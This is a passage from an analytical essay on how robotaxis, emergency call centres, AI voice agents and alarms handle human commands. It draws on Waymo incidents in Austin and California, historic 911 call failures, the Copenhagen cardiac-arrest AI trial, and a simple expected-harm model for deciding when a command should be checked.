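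| Electronic exclusion zone | Two minutes for the company to direct its cars in California; reportedly half an hour in Austin | The message must come from an emergency official |

Hand signals are the only method on the list that officers already use with every other driver. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had confirmed on a closed course that Waymo's cars could recognise instructions from officers. But Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the hearing that since July 2023 his department had seen driverless cars on the city's streets obey traffic signals more readily than officers' directions.

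A robotaxi needs little proof of a person's identity to follow their hand signals, provided it keeps checking for itself that the way is clear. An impostor in a high-visibility jacket could send it down the wrong street, but this would rarely be more than a nuisance.

Stopping the car is even easier. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), its Jaguars will not drive themselves while any door is open, so anyone who can open one can hold the car in place. This suits a crash, where a car that sets off again could injure someone. On Nueces Street, however, the problem was that the car was already stationary. A legal scholar writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society has said that a car arguably shouldn't count as highly automated if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would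 not.

To get a stationary car moving, the responder has to talk to Waymo's staff, who call the car when someone presses any of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel. San Francisco's assistant police chief, Nicole Jones, told federal regulators her officers were frustrated at having to put their heads into robotaxis to speak to the operators, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a WIRED investigation.

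Responders can also call a hotline, directly or through the QR code. Waymo asks them for their name, their agency, the car's licence plate or number, and its location. Staff may ask for more identification. A name and an agency are easy to invent, so the best evidence that a caller is a responder is probably what the car's cameras show, such as a uniform and a patrol car with its lights on.

Manual driving is for instructions that the software can't or shouldn't carry out. During a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025, the California Highway Patrol sent trapped drivers back along the freeway the wrong way. One of the vehicles was a Waymo carrying a passenger. An officer rang the company, which authorised him to take the wheel, and he drove the car to a car park, Mountain View Voice reports. Software shouldn't agree to drive the wrong way on a freeway just because a voice or gesture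 told it to. But manual driving occupies an officer each time, and TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases of it.

An exclusion zone corrects the whole fleet at once, ideally before any car reaches the scene. It also simplifies authentication, because a company can agree on a secure channel with each dispatch centre in advance, whereas it has to assess an unknown hotline caller during the emergency.

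### California's 30 seconds and two minutes

California has gone furthest in setting deadlines for robotaxi companies at emergency scenes. A 2024 law, AB 1777, required companies to give responders a hotline and a voice link, and let emergency officials order exclusion zones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and the main duties towards responders took effect on 1 July.

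A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why deadlines were needed. When the traffic lights went out, Waymos stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives these figures and explains the new rules.

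Companies must now answer the hotline within 30 seconds, and responders near a car must be able to reach staff through its voice link just as fast. The person who answers needs to know what is happening around the car. Remote assistants must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow responders' instructions.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must direct its cars to leave an exclusion zone within two minutes of receiving the message about it. No others may enter until the incident is over.

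Both deadlines cover only part of the delay. The 30-second limit applies only until somebody answers the call. In Austin, the officer was in the driver's seat about 30 seconds after scanning the code, and most of the remaining time was spent disengaging the software, a step for which California sets no time limit. The two-minute limit likewise appears to apply to the company's instruction, not the cars' departure. At 20 km/h a car covers 1,000 feet in about 55 seconds, which would bring the total to about three minutes, far less than half an hour, though a car boxed in by ambulances may not get out at all.

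The 30-second rule will be hardest to meet in large emergencies, when it matters most. In March 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is plenty when cars need help one at a time, but a blackout can leave many needing it at once. If each of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco had taken two minutes of one assistant's time, all 70 would have been busy for about 45 minutes. Waymo has a separate American team for dealing with police and collisions, but that team could run out of people too.

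A bill before California's Senate in the spring, SB 1246, would have required one remote worker for every three cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 needs 1,000 people on duty, which would undo much of the saving from removing the drivers. The bill would also have required companies to clear a drivable car within five minutes and have a technician on the scene within ten. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the industry replied that some stretches of California highway have more than 60 miles between exits. That objection to the ten-minute limit seems right for remote highways but is much less persuasive for downtown San Francisco.

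Penalties are the weakest part of the adopted rules. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, but it carries no specified fine. SB 1246 proposed a $10,000 penalty for each car that obstructed an emergency operation.

### Since 1 July

Neither the DMV nor the companies seem to have published figures on how fast the companies have answered calls or emptied zones since the rules took effect. New reports on immobilised cars should provide some evidence, since they must include how many minutes a car stood in a traffic lane and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. But they will miss a good deal, because a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve or drive it. The car on Nueces Street would qualify, but the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe probably would not if they drove off by themselves once remote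 assistance stepped in.

The clearest evidence so far comes from freeways, where Waymos have responded badly to a closure and to police traffic control. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day, another met a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes a video in which the Waymo tries to pass the patrol cars in the fast lane, an officer swerves to stop it, and it tries to get around him.

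The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but paused its freeway service in other states too. Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return.

A hotline could not have helped on Interstate 280, because the officer was giving his instruction by steering, at speed, and the car had a few seconds to recognise it. At 100 km/h, the car would travel more than 800 metres while he waited 30 seconds for an answer. The communication rules are useful for cars that are already stuck, but moving cars have to recognise the instruction themselves.

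The April rules did help in another way, by allowing the DMV to impose narrower restrictions. It could take Waymo off the freeways, for example, and leave it on city streets. Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it was reluctant to do.

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with responders. It listed cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the usual defence in advance, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It announced meetings by the end of the month where developers were to present solutions.

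Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) treats the letter as aimed at Waymo and notes that NHTSA had not opened an investigation. It was also unclear how the agency would punish anyone. NHTSA says it is drafting new safety guidance and performance standards, but the letter is about cars that fail to notice emergencies. It does not address how a car should decide whose instructions to follow after noticing one.

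Texas has taken a lighter approach. Its cities have not been allowed to regulate driverless cars since 2017, so Austin could only ask Waymo to do better. Under a 2025 law, companies need authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend or revoke it. The Texas Tribune reported that from the end of May 2026 companies would have to certify that their cars can obey traffic laws, and supply a plan for how emergency workers should deal with them.

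A plan alone would have changed little on 1 March. Waymo already had a guide for responders, and local officials said their responders had followed the established protocol. The city lacked an enforceable deadline for the exclusion zone, and the Tribune's account of the Texas rules does not mention one.

### The school bus and the wrong "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It was the first vehicle to do so, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

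Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software after earlier cases of this kind, and Austin's school district had issued at least 25 tickets to Waymo's cars since August. This time the car had stopped correctly, and the human agent made the error. In the terms used for alarms, "No" was a lowering command, and the agent who gave it was fully authorised. Authentication can establish that an agent works for Waymo, but not that the agent is looking at the right part of the picture.

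The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent got it wrong, but the prompt's wording can't have helped. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" could mean that either condition is false. Someone who was sure it was a school bus but couldn't see the lights clearly might give the same answer as someone who thought it was a city bus. The prompt also left out what the car would do with the answer. Asking "May I pass this bus?" would have reminded the agent that children might be crossing.

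An even better prompt would have asked about something visible, such as "Is the stop arm extended?", and offered "can't tell" as a reply. The quoted prompt also left out the car's reading of the signals and its reason for stopping. An agent who knew that the software had detected flashing red lights would have had reason to look again. But people who are told the software's reading tend to agree with it, which defeats the purpose of asking them. One way to avoid this is to collect the agent's answer first and show the software's reading only if the two conflict.

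The four other cars may also have misled the agent. When drivers keep passing a bus, it looks as though the bus isn't loading, and the last of the four passed between the question and the answer. This is speculation, but it is a reason for the car to treat the behaviour of other traffic as weak evidence when children may be involved.

Much of the concern in Congress is about remote workers in the Philippines, where Waymo has half its agents, but the agent in this case was in Michigan. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Senator Edward Markey (2026) made the broader complaint that companies' standards and qualifications for remote workers "vary widely".

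### When the car should doubt the answer

A human answer shouldn't automatically settle the matter. Suppose the car's cameras make it 95% likely that the bus is loading, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability is:

P(loading, given "No") = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 28%

So even after a very reliable agent answered "No", there would still be a more than one in four chance that children were boarding, which is far too high for the robotaxi to drive past. A second "No" from another agent would bring the chance below 1%, unless the same confusing question or blurred image had misled both agents.

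The numbers are invented, and the car on Oltorf Street may have been much less certain, as its decision to ask suggests. But the calculation indicates that doubting the answer is worthwhile when the car has strong evidence of its own, the answer would make it less cautious, and waiting does little harm. Here, waiting would have meant perhaps another minute behind a bus. The car could have asked again in plainer words or waited until the stop arms folded in.

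The answer should also expire. The arms were still out when the car pulled away, so its cameras may have been picking up new evidence against the "No" as it moved.

None of this justifies doubting the firefighters at Sixth and Guadalupe, who could see the ambulances, the corridor and the empty road ahead. A remote agent sees mainly what the car's own cameras send. Waiting was also harmful there, and the car could easily check that the command was safe by creeping forward and stopping if anything was in the way. The reasons for questioning a lowering command from Michigan therefore may not justify ignoring a wave from the roadside.

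### Should police have an override code?

Some of the delay in Austin came from having to ask the company's permission. A code that let an officer unlock a car and move it at once might have saved a minute or more. It would also have worked during San Francisco's blackout, when the people who could give permission weren't answering the phone.

A shared code would be hard to keep secret because thousands of people would need to know it. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies. If they all shared one code, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 97%. Anyone who obtained the code could take any car in the fleet, including cars carrying passengers. Police could also abuse it, for example to detain a passenger without leaving a record at the company.

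People do exploit these features when they find them. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car, and they used cones to stop the cars in the street. This required no code and could only make a car stop, but a code that makes a car go would attract people with worse motives.

Individual credentials would be much safer than a shared secret. A dispatcher who knows which officer is at the scene could send that officer a code that works once, for one car, for ten minutes. A leaked code would soon expire, and the log would show who used it. The system would also need a version that works without a mobile network, such as a physical key kept in each patrol car, because a disaster that disrupts the cars may also take down the network. If a key is lost, the agency can report it and the company can cancel it.

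The other protection is to limit what the override can do. An officer clearing a path for an ambulance needs to move a car perhaps 50 metres at walking pace. The override could allow this while the car keeps its collision avoidance on, leaves the doors unlocked for any passenger and notifies the company. A thief would gain little from such a short, slow move. The officer should still have to call the company for anything more, such as driving a passenger the wrong way down a freeway.

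This would also suit cars without a steering wheel, which a bill in Congress would specifically allow. SB 1246, by contrast, required an emergency steering wheel in every commercial driverless car. Any officer already knows how to use a steering wheel, but it lets whoever gets in drive the car as far as they like, so the check on who may use it has to be stricter. That check caused the one-minute delay in Austin.

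## Emergency calls: when the caller disputes the classification

On 5 January 1984, Larry Boff called the Dallas fire department to ask for an ambulance for his stepmother. The department sent one only after he had argued with two of its employees for several minutes, and she was dead when it arrived, according to an AP report in The Hereford Brand (1984). Whether an ambulance went depended on the classification made by a nurse on the phone who, unlike Boff, could not see the patient.

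Software now does part of that nurse's work in some call centres, and callers still have to get a person or the software to accept what they say.

### How a request became an argument

In *When words fail*, Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988) went through the Dallas recording line by line and concluded that the effect of words in such a call depends on what came before them and on how the other person treats them.

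Boff gave his address and asked for an ambulance. When the first call-taker asked what the problem was, he answered that if he knew, he wouldn't be calling. He had apparently taken the question as a request for a diagnosis, which he could not give, but his reply sounded to the staff like a refusal to answer.

The call-taker passed Boff to the nurse, who asked for the address and the problem again. To Boff, this was starting over with a second person who had not yet agreed to help. He told her that his stepmother was having difficulty breathing. This was a raising command and contained the most important fact in the call, but the nurse continued with her list of questions.

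She then asked to speak to the patient. A nurse has good reason to want a first-hand account, but the request also implied that Boff's word was not enough. He said his stepmother seemed incoherent, which is a second danger sign in someone struggling to breathe. The nurse asked why she was incoherent, as if he had to defend the claim, and he replied, "How the hell do I know?"

The nurse objected to the caller's language, he called her questions stupid, and from then on they were arguing about manners. When she told him that ambulances went only to life-threatening emergencies, he said that this was one, but by then it sounded like an attempt to win the argument. Her supervisor came on the line and argued with him too.

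BusinessGhana's *The simple words that save lives* reports that paramedics set out 13 minutes after the dispatcher hung up. It also cites Salt Lake City's fire surgeon, who thought Boff had said enough to justify the largest response available. Sociologist Tanya Stivers explains in the article that callers often treat questions as gatekeeping and think they must answer a certain way to get help. Some of the questions had harmless purposes that Boff could not have guessed. The question about whether he lived in a house or an apartment, for example, was meant to help the crew choose which stretcher to bring.

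But he was right about the gatekeeping. The nurses' job in Dallas was to screen calls, and a bad answer could mean that no ambulance was sent.

The department fired the nurse, demoted her supervisor and suspended the screening programme. Suspending the programme did most to address the cause, because callers had to convince any nurse in that job before an ambulance was sent. A call-taker who has already sent an ambulance can ask the same questions without starting an argument. In the script for suspected cardiac arrest in the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Telecommunicator CPR Program Dispatch Protocols Transfer*, the call-taker dispatches the crew, says "I am sending an ambulance now", and only then transfers the caller to a colleague for instructions.

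### Too few questions, and too little emotion

After Dallas, some people blamed the questions callers were asked. *Priority Dispatching Vs. Call Screening* (Stout, 1984) quotes an anonymous caller who rang the ambulance service in Tulsa, Oklahoma, demanded that any ambulance he ever needed come with "No Questions", and hung up.

A case in Los Angeles suggests that a dispatcher's questions can help a caller get an ambulance, although the questions Boff faced seemed to stand in the way of one. The family of Ziporah Lam called for help three times in 30 minutes on 26 December 1987. The Los Angeles Times (1988) obtained the recording and found that the dispatchers never asked her age or whether she was conscious and breathing, questions that would have got the family an ambulance.

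Call-takers also use the caller's manner as evidence, which can mislead them in either direction. *Where Trouble Starts* (Nattrass and Watermeyer, 2024) analyses a South African call from a man who said in a flat, hesitant voice that he needed an ambulance, but didn't explain why until well into the conversation. The call-taker asked whether he was the patient, and when he said that someone had attacked his family, she suggested that he needed the police instead. She later testified that his lack of emotion made her doubt him. The call lasted more than 23 minutes.

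A court later convicted the caller of murdering three members of his family with an axe. The call-taker was therefore right to find him strange, but she should not have doubted the emergency, because a fourth victim was alive with a severe head injury and needed an ambulance whoever had called. Sending a crew would have established whether anyone was hurt, and checking a caller's honesty is a poor substitute for that.

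Nattrass and Watermeyer also review research that found call-takers tend to respond sooner to people who say "you must send an ambulance" than to people who say "please". Call-takers are also more likely to delay if the caller asks for an ambulance without describing the problem. Software trained on past calls and their outcomes could learn the same pattern, unless its developers test it with the same symptoms described in different tones of voice.

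Even a willing listener can lose track of the important fact among the details. *Something really weird has happened* (2015) describes an emergency call that preceded a tragedy. Questions about the caller's identity, location and role kept diverting attention from the danger. Each question was sensible by itself, and a form with a required field for each would have had the same effect.

### Scripts, codes and upgrades

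Most call-takers now use scripts that developed from a set of cards by Jeff Clawson, the Salt Lake City fire surgeon. In a piece printed with Stout's article, he lists four facts to establish on every call: the main complaint, the patient's age, whether they are conscious and whether they are breathing. Further questions depend on the complaint.

Clawson teaches call-takers to ask for symptoms instead of diagnoses, such as "chest pain" instead of "heart problem". Boff could have answered that kind of question from the start, because he knew how his stepmother was breathing even though he didn't know what was wrong with her.

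The answers lead to a code, and the code determines what the centre sends. A list from Greenville County in South Carolina shows how one extra fact changes the response to a patient with back pain:

| What the caller reports | Code | Response level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Back pain without an injury | 5-A-1 | Alpha |
| Also difficulty breathing | 5-C-4 | Charlie |
| Also fainted, aged 50 or over | 5-C-3 | Charlie |
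| Also not alert | 5-D-1 | Charlie |

The first number in the code identifies the complaint, the letter its severity, with Alpha the lowest level, and the last number the particular finding. If a caller reports her husband's back pain and adds two minutes later that he has fainted, the call-taker changes the code and the centre upgrades the response. The caller doesn't have to dispute the first classification or know that it exists, but she does have to mention the symptom, and the call-taker has to recognise it as new information.

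The Wisconsin script also lists ordinary words that should trigger an upgrade. If the caller describes the patient's breathing as "gasping", "gurgling", "snoring now and then" or "barely breathing", the call-taker treats it as a possible cardiac arrest. A person whose heart has stopped can make these sounds, and a bystander may easily report them as breathing. If the call-taker only asked "Is he breathing?", the caller could answer yes in good faith and the call-taker could miss the arrest.

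Heidi Kevoe-Feldman, who studies emergency calls, told BusinessGhana's source that callers asked about something like a patient's colour may need a menu of at least three possible answers, so as not to push them towards a wrong one. The remote worker who told a Waymo to pass a school bus also needed a third option.

A call-taker can also invite corrections. The same article describes a study of American doctors' appointments in which 90% of patients with a further concern raised it when the doctor asked if there was "something else", compared with 53% when the doctor asked about "anything else". Emergency calls differ from doctors' appointments, but asking "Is there something else I should know?" takes two seconds and might have given the South African caller another chance to correct the call-taker.

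### Missed and over-rated calls

Classifying a call too high is a less visible error than classifying it too low, but it also harms people, including those in other cars and patients whose nearest ambulance is busy with a minor call such as a cat bite. Clawson reports that 33.4% of the Salt Lake City fire department's emergency responses had been unnecessary, and that the cards safely eliminated them. The city's fleet managers also reported 78% fewer accidents involving emergency vehicles.

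Clawson's evidence that the cuts were safe is weaker. He reports no serious problems or complaints, but a patient who waited longer than necessary may not know that the code caused the delay. Stout raises the same objection to systems that send a less qualified crew to calls that sound minor. Unless somebody with advanced training also examines those patients, he argues, nobody can know how often the telephone assessment was wrong. He wanted every ambulance to carry a fully equipped crew. Both men had something to promote, since Clawson had invented the cards and Stout advised ambulance services built on the other model, but Stout's point about measurement is sound.

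Dispatch agencies can get the data by tracking the calls that nurses send back. CONFIRE, a dispatch agency in California, passes some 911 callers to a nurse instead of sending a crew. The nurse can upgrade a call by returning it for first responders. CONFIRE (2025) tabulates how many of the returned calls led to an ambulance journey, by type of call. A high figure for one type would suggest that the script is sending the wrong patients to the nurse. These figures leave out anyone whom the nurse wrongly reassured.

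Cardiac arrest is easier to study because ambulance crews can confirm it. It is also the emergency in which the first misreading costs most.

### A better listener that changed little

Researchers in Copenhagen gave dispatchers software that transcribed each call to Denmark's emergency number live and estimated from the words whether the patient's heart had stopped. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the software, run between September 2018 and December 2019.

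The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. For each flagged call, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an alert or work as usual.

| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Arrests the dispatcher missed | 22 | 32 |

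The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse with the alerts to 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. If 2.6 points is the true effect, the alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses.

The software caught 85.0% of all confirmed arrests and dispatchers without alerts caught 77.5%, but they mostly caught the same ones. Dispatchers working alone recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software flagged. Obeying every alert would therefore have gained them only the other 9.5% of flagged arrests, or about 8 of every 100 confirmed arrests.

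Obeying every alert would also have been tiresome, because only one flagged call in eight was a confirmed cardiac arrest. The dispatchers saw about five alerts a day between them, so each had little chance to learn when the software was right. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool did not explain its predictions. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was breathing could therefore get an alert that contradicted the caller without giving a reason.

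The Copenhagen alert gave dispatchers a classification to trust, but they needed to know what to ask next. An alert that quoted the caller would have been easier to use. For example, "Caller said 'gurgling': ask how often he breathes" gives the dispatcher something to do in the next five seconds, and the caller's answer can prove the software wrong.

Later work suggested that speed was the more promising benefit. Byrsell and colleagues (2021) ran a similar model on recorded Swedish calls, including 851 cardiac arrests. It recognised 36% of them within the first minute, compared with 25% for the dispatchers, although the totals by the end of the call were almost equal (86% and 84%). Because the study used recordings, it could not test whether dispatchers would have acted on the earlier warning. Both models are much less capable than current ones, so the Danish trial is now more useful as evidence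 of how people respond to alerts than of what software can detect.

### When software answers the phone

By 2026, some American call centres had gone from using AI to assist dispatchers on screen to having it speak with callers. The voice agents answer non-emergency lines, which people use to report problems such as noise, parked cars and old thefts. At Lake County 911 in Indiana, which is short of staff, an agent called AVA had taken more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026).

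Others followed within weeks of each other. Police in Colorado Springs launched an agent in September (Smith, 2026, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*). Boulder's police announced an agent named Ashley in October, built on technology from Axon, the maker of Tasers (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). WHRO's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reported similar plans in Virginia. A regional centre in Massachusetts chose a phased introduction with support for several languages (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Salt Lake County's centre set 4 December as its start date and kept trained dispatchers on 911 (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*).

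Agents kept off 911 still encounter emergencies. People ring the wrong number, or have chest pain and don't want to make a fuss, or report a noisy neighbour and then hear a scream. An agent on a non-emergency line initially classifies the situation as "not an emergency" because of the number the caller dialled, and anyone in real trouble has to get that classification changed.

A call can reach a human if the software detects an emergency from what the caller describes, or if the caller asks for a person. Both routes need to work, because they fail for different callers. Somebody who mentions in passing that her father's speech has gone funny may not realise that this could be a stroke, and so may not ask for a person, which is why the software has to detect it. If the software misinterprets a description, the caller has to be able to reach a person by asking.

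Suppose, using invented numbers, that 350 of 35,000 calls (1%) are real emergencies and the software recognises 98% of them. It misses seven. If four-fifths of those seven callers then ask for a person and get one, only one or two remain stuck, so a simple way to reach a person can add a lot to a good classifier. The number of calls answered, however large, doesn't measure safety, because it includes all seven missed emergencies.

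The agent must transfer any caller who asks for a person, without conditions. If it responds to "I need a person" by asking what the problem is, it repeats the mistake of the Dallas call, however patiently and politely it asks. A human who picks up a needless transfer loses perhaps 20 seconds and can pass the call back. If many callers learn to ask for a person straight away, the centre loses the time it hoped to save. It could accept that on an ordinary evening. When every dispatcher is busy, it could ask these callers one short question ("Is anyone hurt or in danger?"), provided that "yes" and "I don't know" both lead to a human.

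The software's reaction time is only part of the delay. If the greeting takes eight seconds, the caller's first sentence seven and the transfer another fifteen, a human hears about the emergency after half a minute. The caller then has to begin again, as Boff did with the nurse, unless the agent passes on the address and what the caller has said. The agent should also stay on the line until somebody answers, because the transferred call may go unanswered.

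Some systems redirect callers to other organisations. *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026) describes one that automatically sends calls to the correct agency so that police have more time for crime. Most people who ring the police about a broken street lamp will be glad to be redirected. But a wrong transfer is harder to undo than a wrong answer, because the caller is now talking to the council, which may have no quick way of sending an emergency back.

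Call centres could measure all this from their existing records, which show how many calls the agent transferred, how long each caller waited for a human, and whether anyone rang 911 from the same number within the next hour. Those 911 calls would include many of the emergencies the agent missed, just as CONFIRE's returned calls reveal problems with its nurse line. An outside reviewer should also listen to a random sample of the calls that ended with the agent, because some callers in trouble never ring back.

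### Callers who cannot speak freely

The callers so far could describe what they saw, but someone hiding from an attacker may not be able to speak. In Britain, they can use the Silent Solution. When a person rings 999 from a mobile and says nothing, the operator asks them to cough or tap the handset. If the operator still can't tell whether they need help, the call goes to a recorded police message, which tells the caller to press 55. Pressing 55 connects them to the local police, and the call ends if they press nothing.

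This is a raising command that needs no speech. It also distinguishes deliberate calls from accidental ones better than five presses of a power button, because the caller has to press the right key when instructed, which a phone in a pocket will rarely do. The keypress does not give the police the caller's location, so an operator may still have to find out the address with yes-or-no questions and taps.

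The system treats silence as a sign that the caller doesn't need help, whereas a phone that has detected a crash treats it as a sign that the user does. The system does this because police couldn't send a patrol to every silent call. In 2019 the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, said about 5,000 silent calls reached the system each day, and callers pressed 55 in about 50 of them. But if even one in a thousand of the other 4,950 was genuine, the system would cut off about five people in danger every day.

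Kerry Power, one such caller, rang 999 from her home in Plymouth in December 2013 and stayed silent, apparently believing that the police would come. She didn't press 55, the call ended, and her former partner killed her. The watchdog began its campaign to publicise the system in 2019. Publicity helps, but the system should not depend on it, because the people who most need to follow the recorded instruction are also listening for an attacker. Callers on landlines do not need to press 55. The operator can usually see their address and can connect them to the police if there is only background noise.

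Some callers can speak but cannot openly say what they mean. In November 2019, a woman in Oregon, Ohio, called 911 because a man was attacking her mother, and pretended to order a pizza. The dispatcher told her that she had the wrong number. She could dispute this only by insisting that he didn't understand. He worked out what she meant and asked questions she could answer with a yes or a pizza topping. A voice agent that is good at redirecting wrong numbers would need to treat a caller's refusal to be redirected as a reason to bring in a human.

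Deaf callers have faced a more basic version of this problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Wife Dies After Police Hang Up on 911 Call* describes how Irving Linden, who was deaf, used a text telephone to report that his wife, Sylvia, could not breathe properly. The operator hung up, and Linden waited for a reply without knowing that the line was dead. The police said the hang-up delayed help by about ten minutes, and Sylvia died before paramedics arrived. A system that ends a call for lack of speech should at least tell the caller, on the screen as well as by sound.

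### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters and medical aid, or to triage emergency patients. A tool that does only a narrow procedural task can be exempt, which might cover software that only transcribes calls. The Copenhagen model would be hard to exempt because it assessed what was wrong with the patient.

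The rule applies less clearly to voice agents on non-emergency lines, because a supplier could argue that they never handle emergency calls. But these agents are classifying calls when they decide whether to transfer someone to an emergency dispatcher, and the rule exists to protect the callers they misclassify.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to:

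- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is failing;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- disregard, override or reverse what it recommends;
- stop it safely.

Call centres must also give the job to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

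The requirements fit the Copenhagen arrangement well because dispatchers there could ignore any alert, but they fit a voice agent less well. If the agent handles a call from start to finish, a supervisor can override it only by listening in or by reading a transcript in time, and one person cannot follow 20 conversations at once. The caller will usually be the first to know that the agent is wrong.

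Article 14 gives that caller no power to correct the classification. Oversight belongs to the call centre's staff, who may agree with it. In Dallas, one person made the decision and another supervised her, and either could have sent the ambulance at any moment. A centre could meet the Act's requirements and still leave a caller arguing, so it would have to choose to add the unconditional route to a person.

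## How much proof a command should need

A call centre can hand a doubtful case to a person, but an alarm or a car often has to decide alone. It can obey a command at once or check it first, but checking also delays good commands and rejects some of them.

### When a check is worth the wait

Let p be the chance that a command is right and comes from someone entitled to give it. The remaining commands are bad: honest mistakes, misfires, or orders from an intruder. If obeying a bad command does harm H, a system that obeys everything at once causes an expected harm per command of:

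(1 − p)H

Now add a check that catches a share a of the bad commands. Every good command has to wait for it, at a harm of d, and the check wrongly refuses a share r of them, at a harm of R each. The expected harm becomes:

(1 − p)(1 − a)H + p(d + rR)

The check is therefore better than obeying at once when:

(1 − p)aH > p(d + rR)

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. This assumes that delaying a bad command does no harm.

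The amount of proof a command should need can vary widely, as two examples with invented numbers show. Both use a scale on which a death counts as 1,000 and a minor nuisance as 1. In the first, a home system classifies a man on the sofa as asleep, but his daughter says his heart has stopped and tells the system to call an ambulance. In the second, a smoke alarm's readings look like a real fire, but a resident says it is only the toaster.

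| | Raising: "his heart has stopped" | Lowering: "it's only the toaster" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p, chance that the command is good | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| a, share of bad commands caught | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H, harm of obeying a bad command | 1 | 1,000 |
| d, harm of the delay | 17 | 0.05 |
| r, share of good commands refused | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| R, harm of refusing a good command | 1,000 | 1 |
| Harm prevented by the check | 0.09 | 18 |
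| Harm caused by the check | About 60 | About 0.15 |

The system should call the ambulance at once. Checking first would be worthwhile only if a needless call did at least about 670 units of harm, or two-thirds as much as a death. The system should check the toaster claim, even though people who make it are right 49 times in 50. Checking would still be worthwhile if only one such command in 5,000 were bad.

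The system obeys the less reliable command and questions the more reliable one because wrongly obeying the second would do much more harm.

### What ten seconds cost

The value of 17 for the delay comes from survival figures for cardiac arrest. According to CARES, an American registry of cardiac arrests, a patient's chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without CPR or defibrillation. If the upper figure is read as percentage points, a ten-second check lowers the chance of survival by about 1.7 points, or 17 units if a death counts as 1,000.

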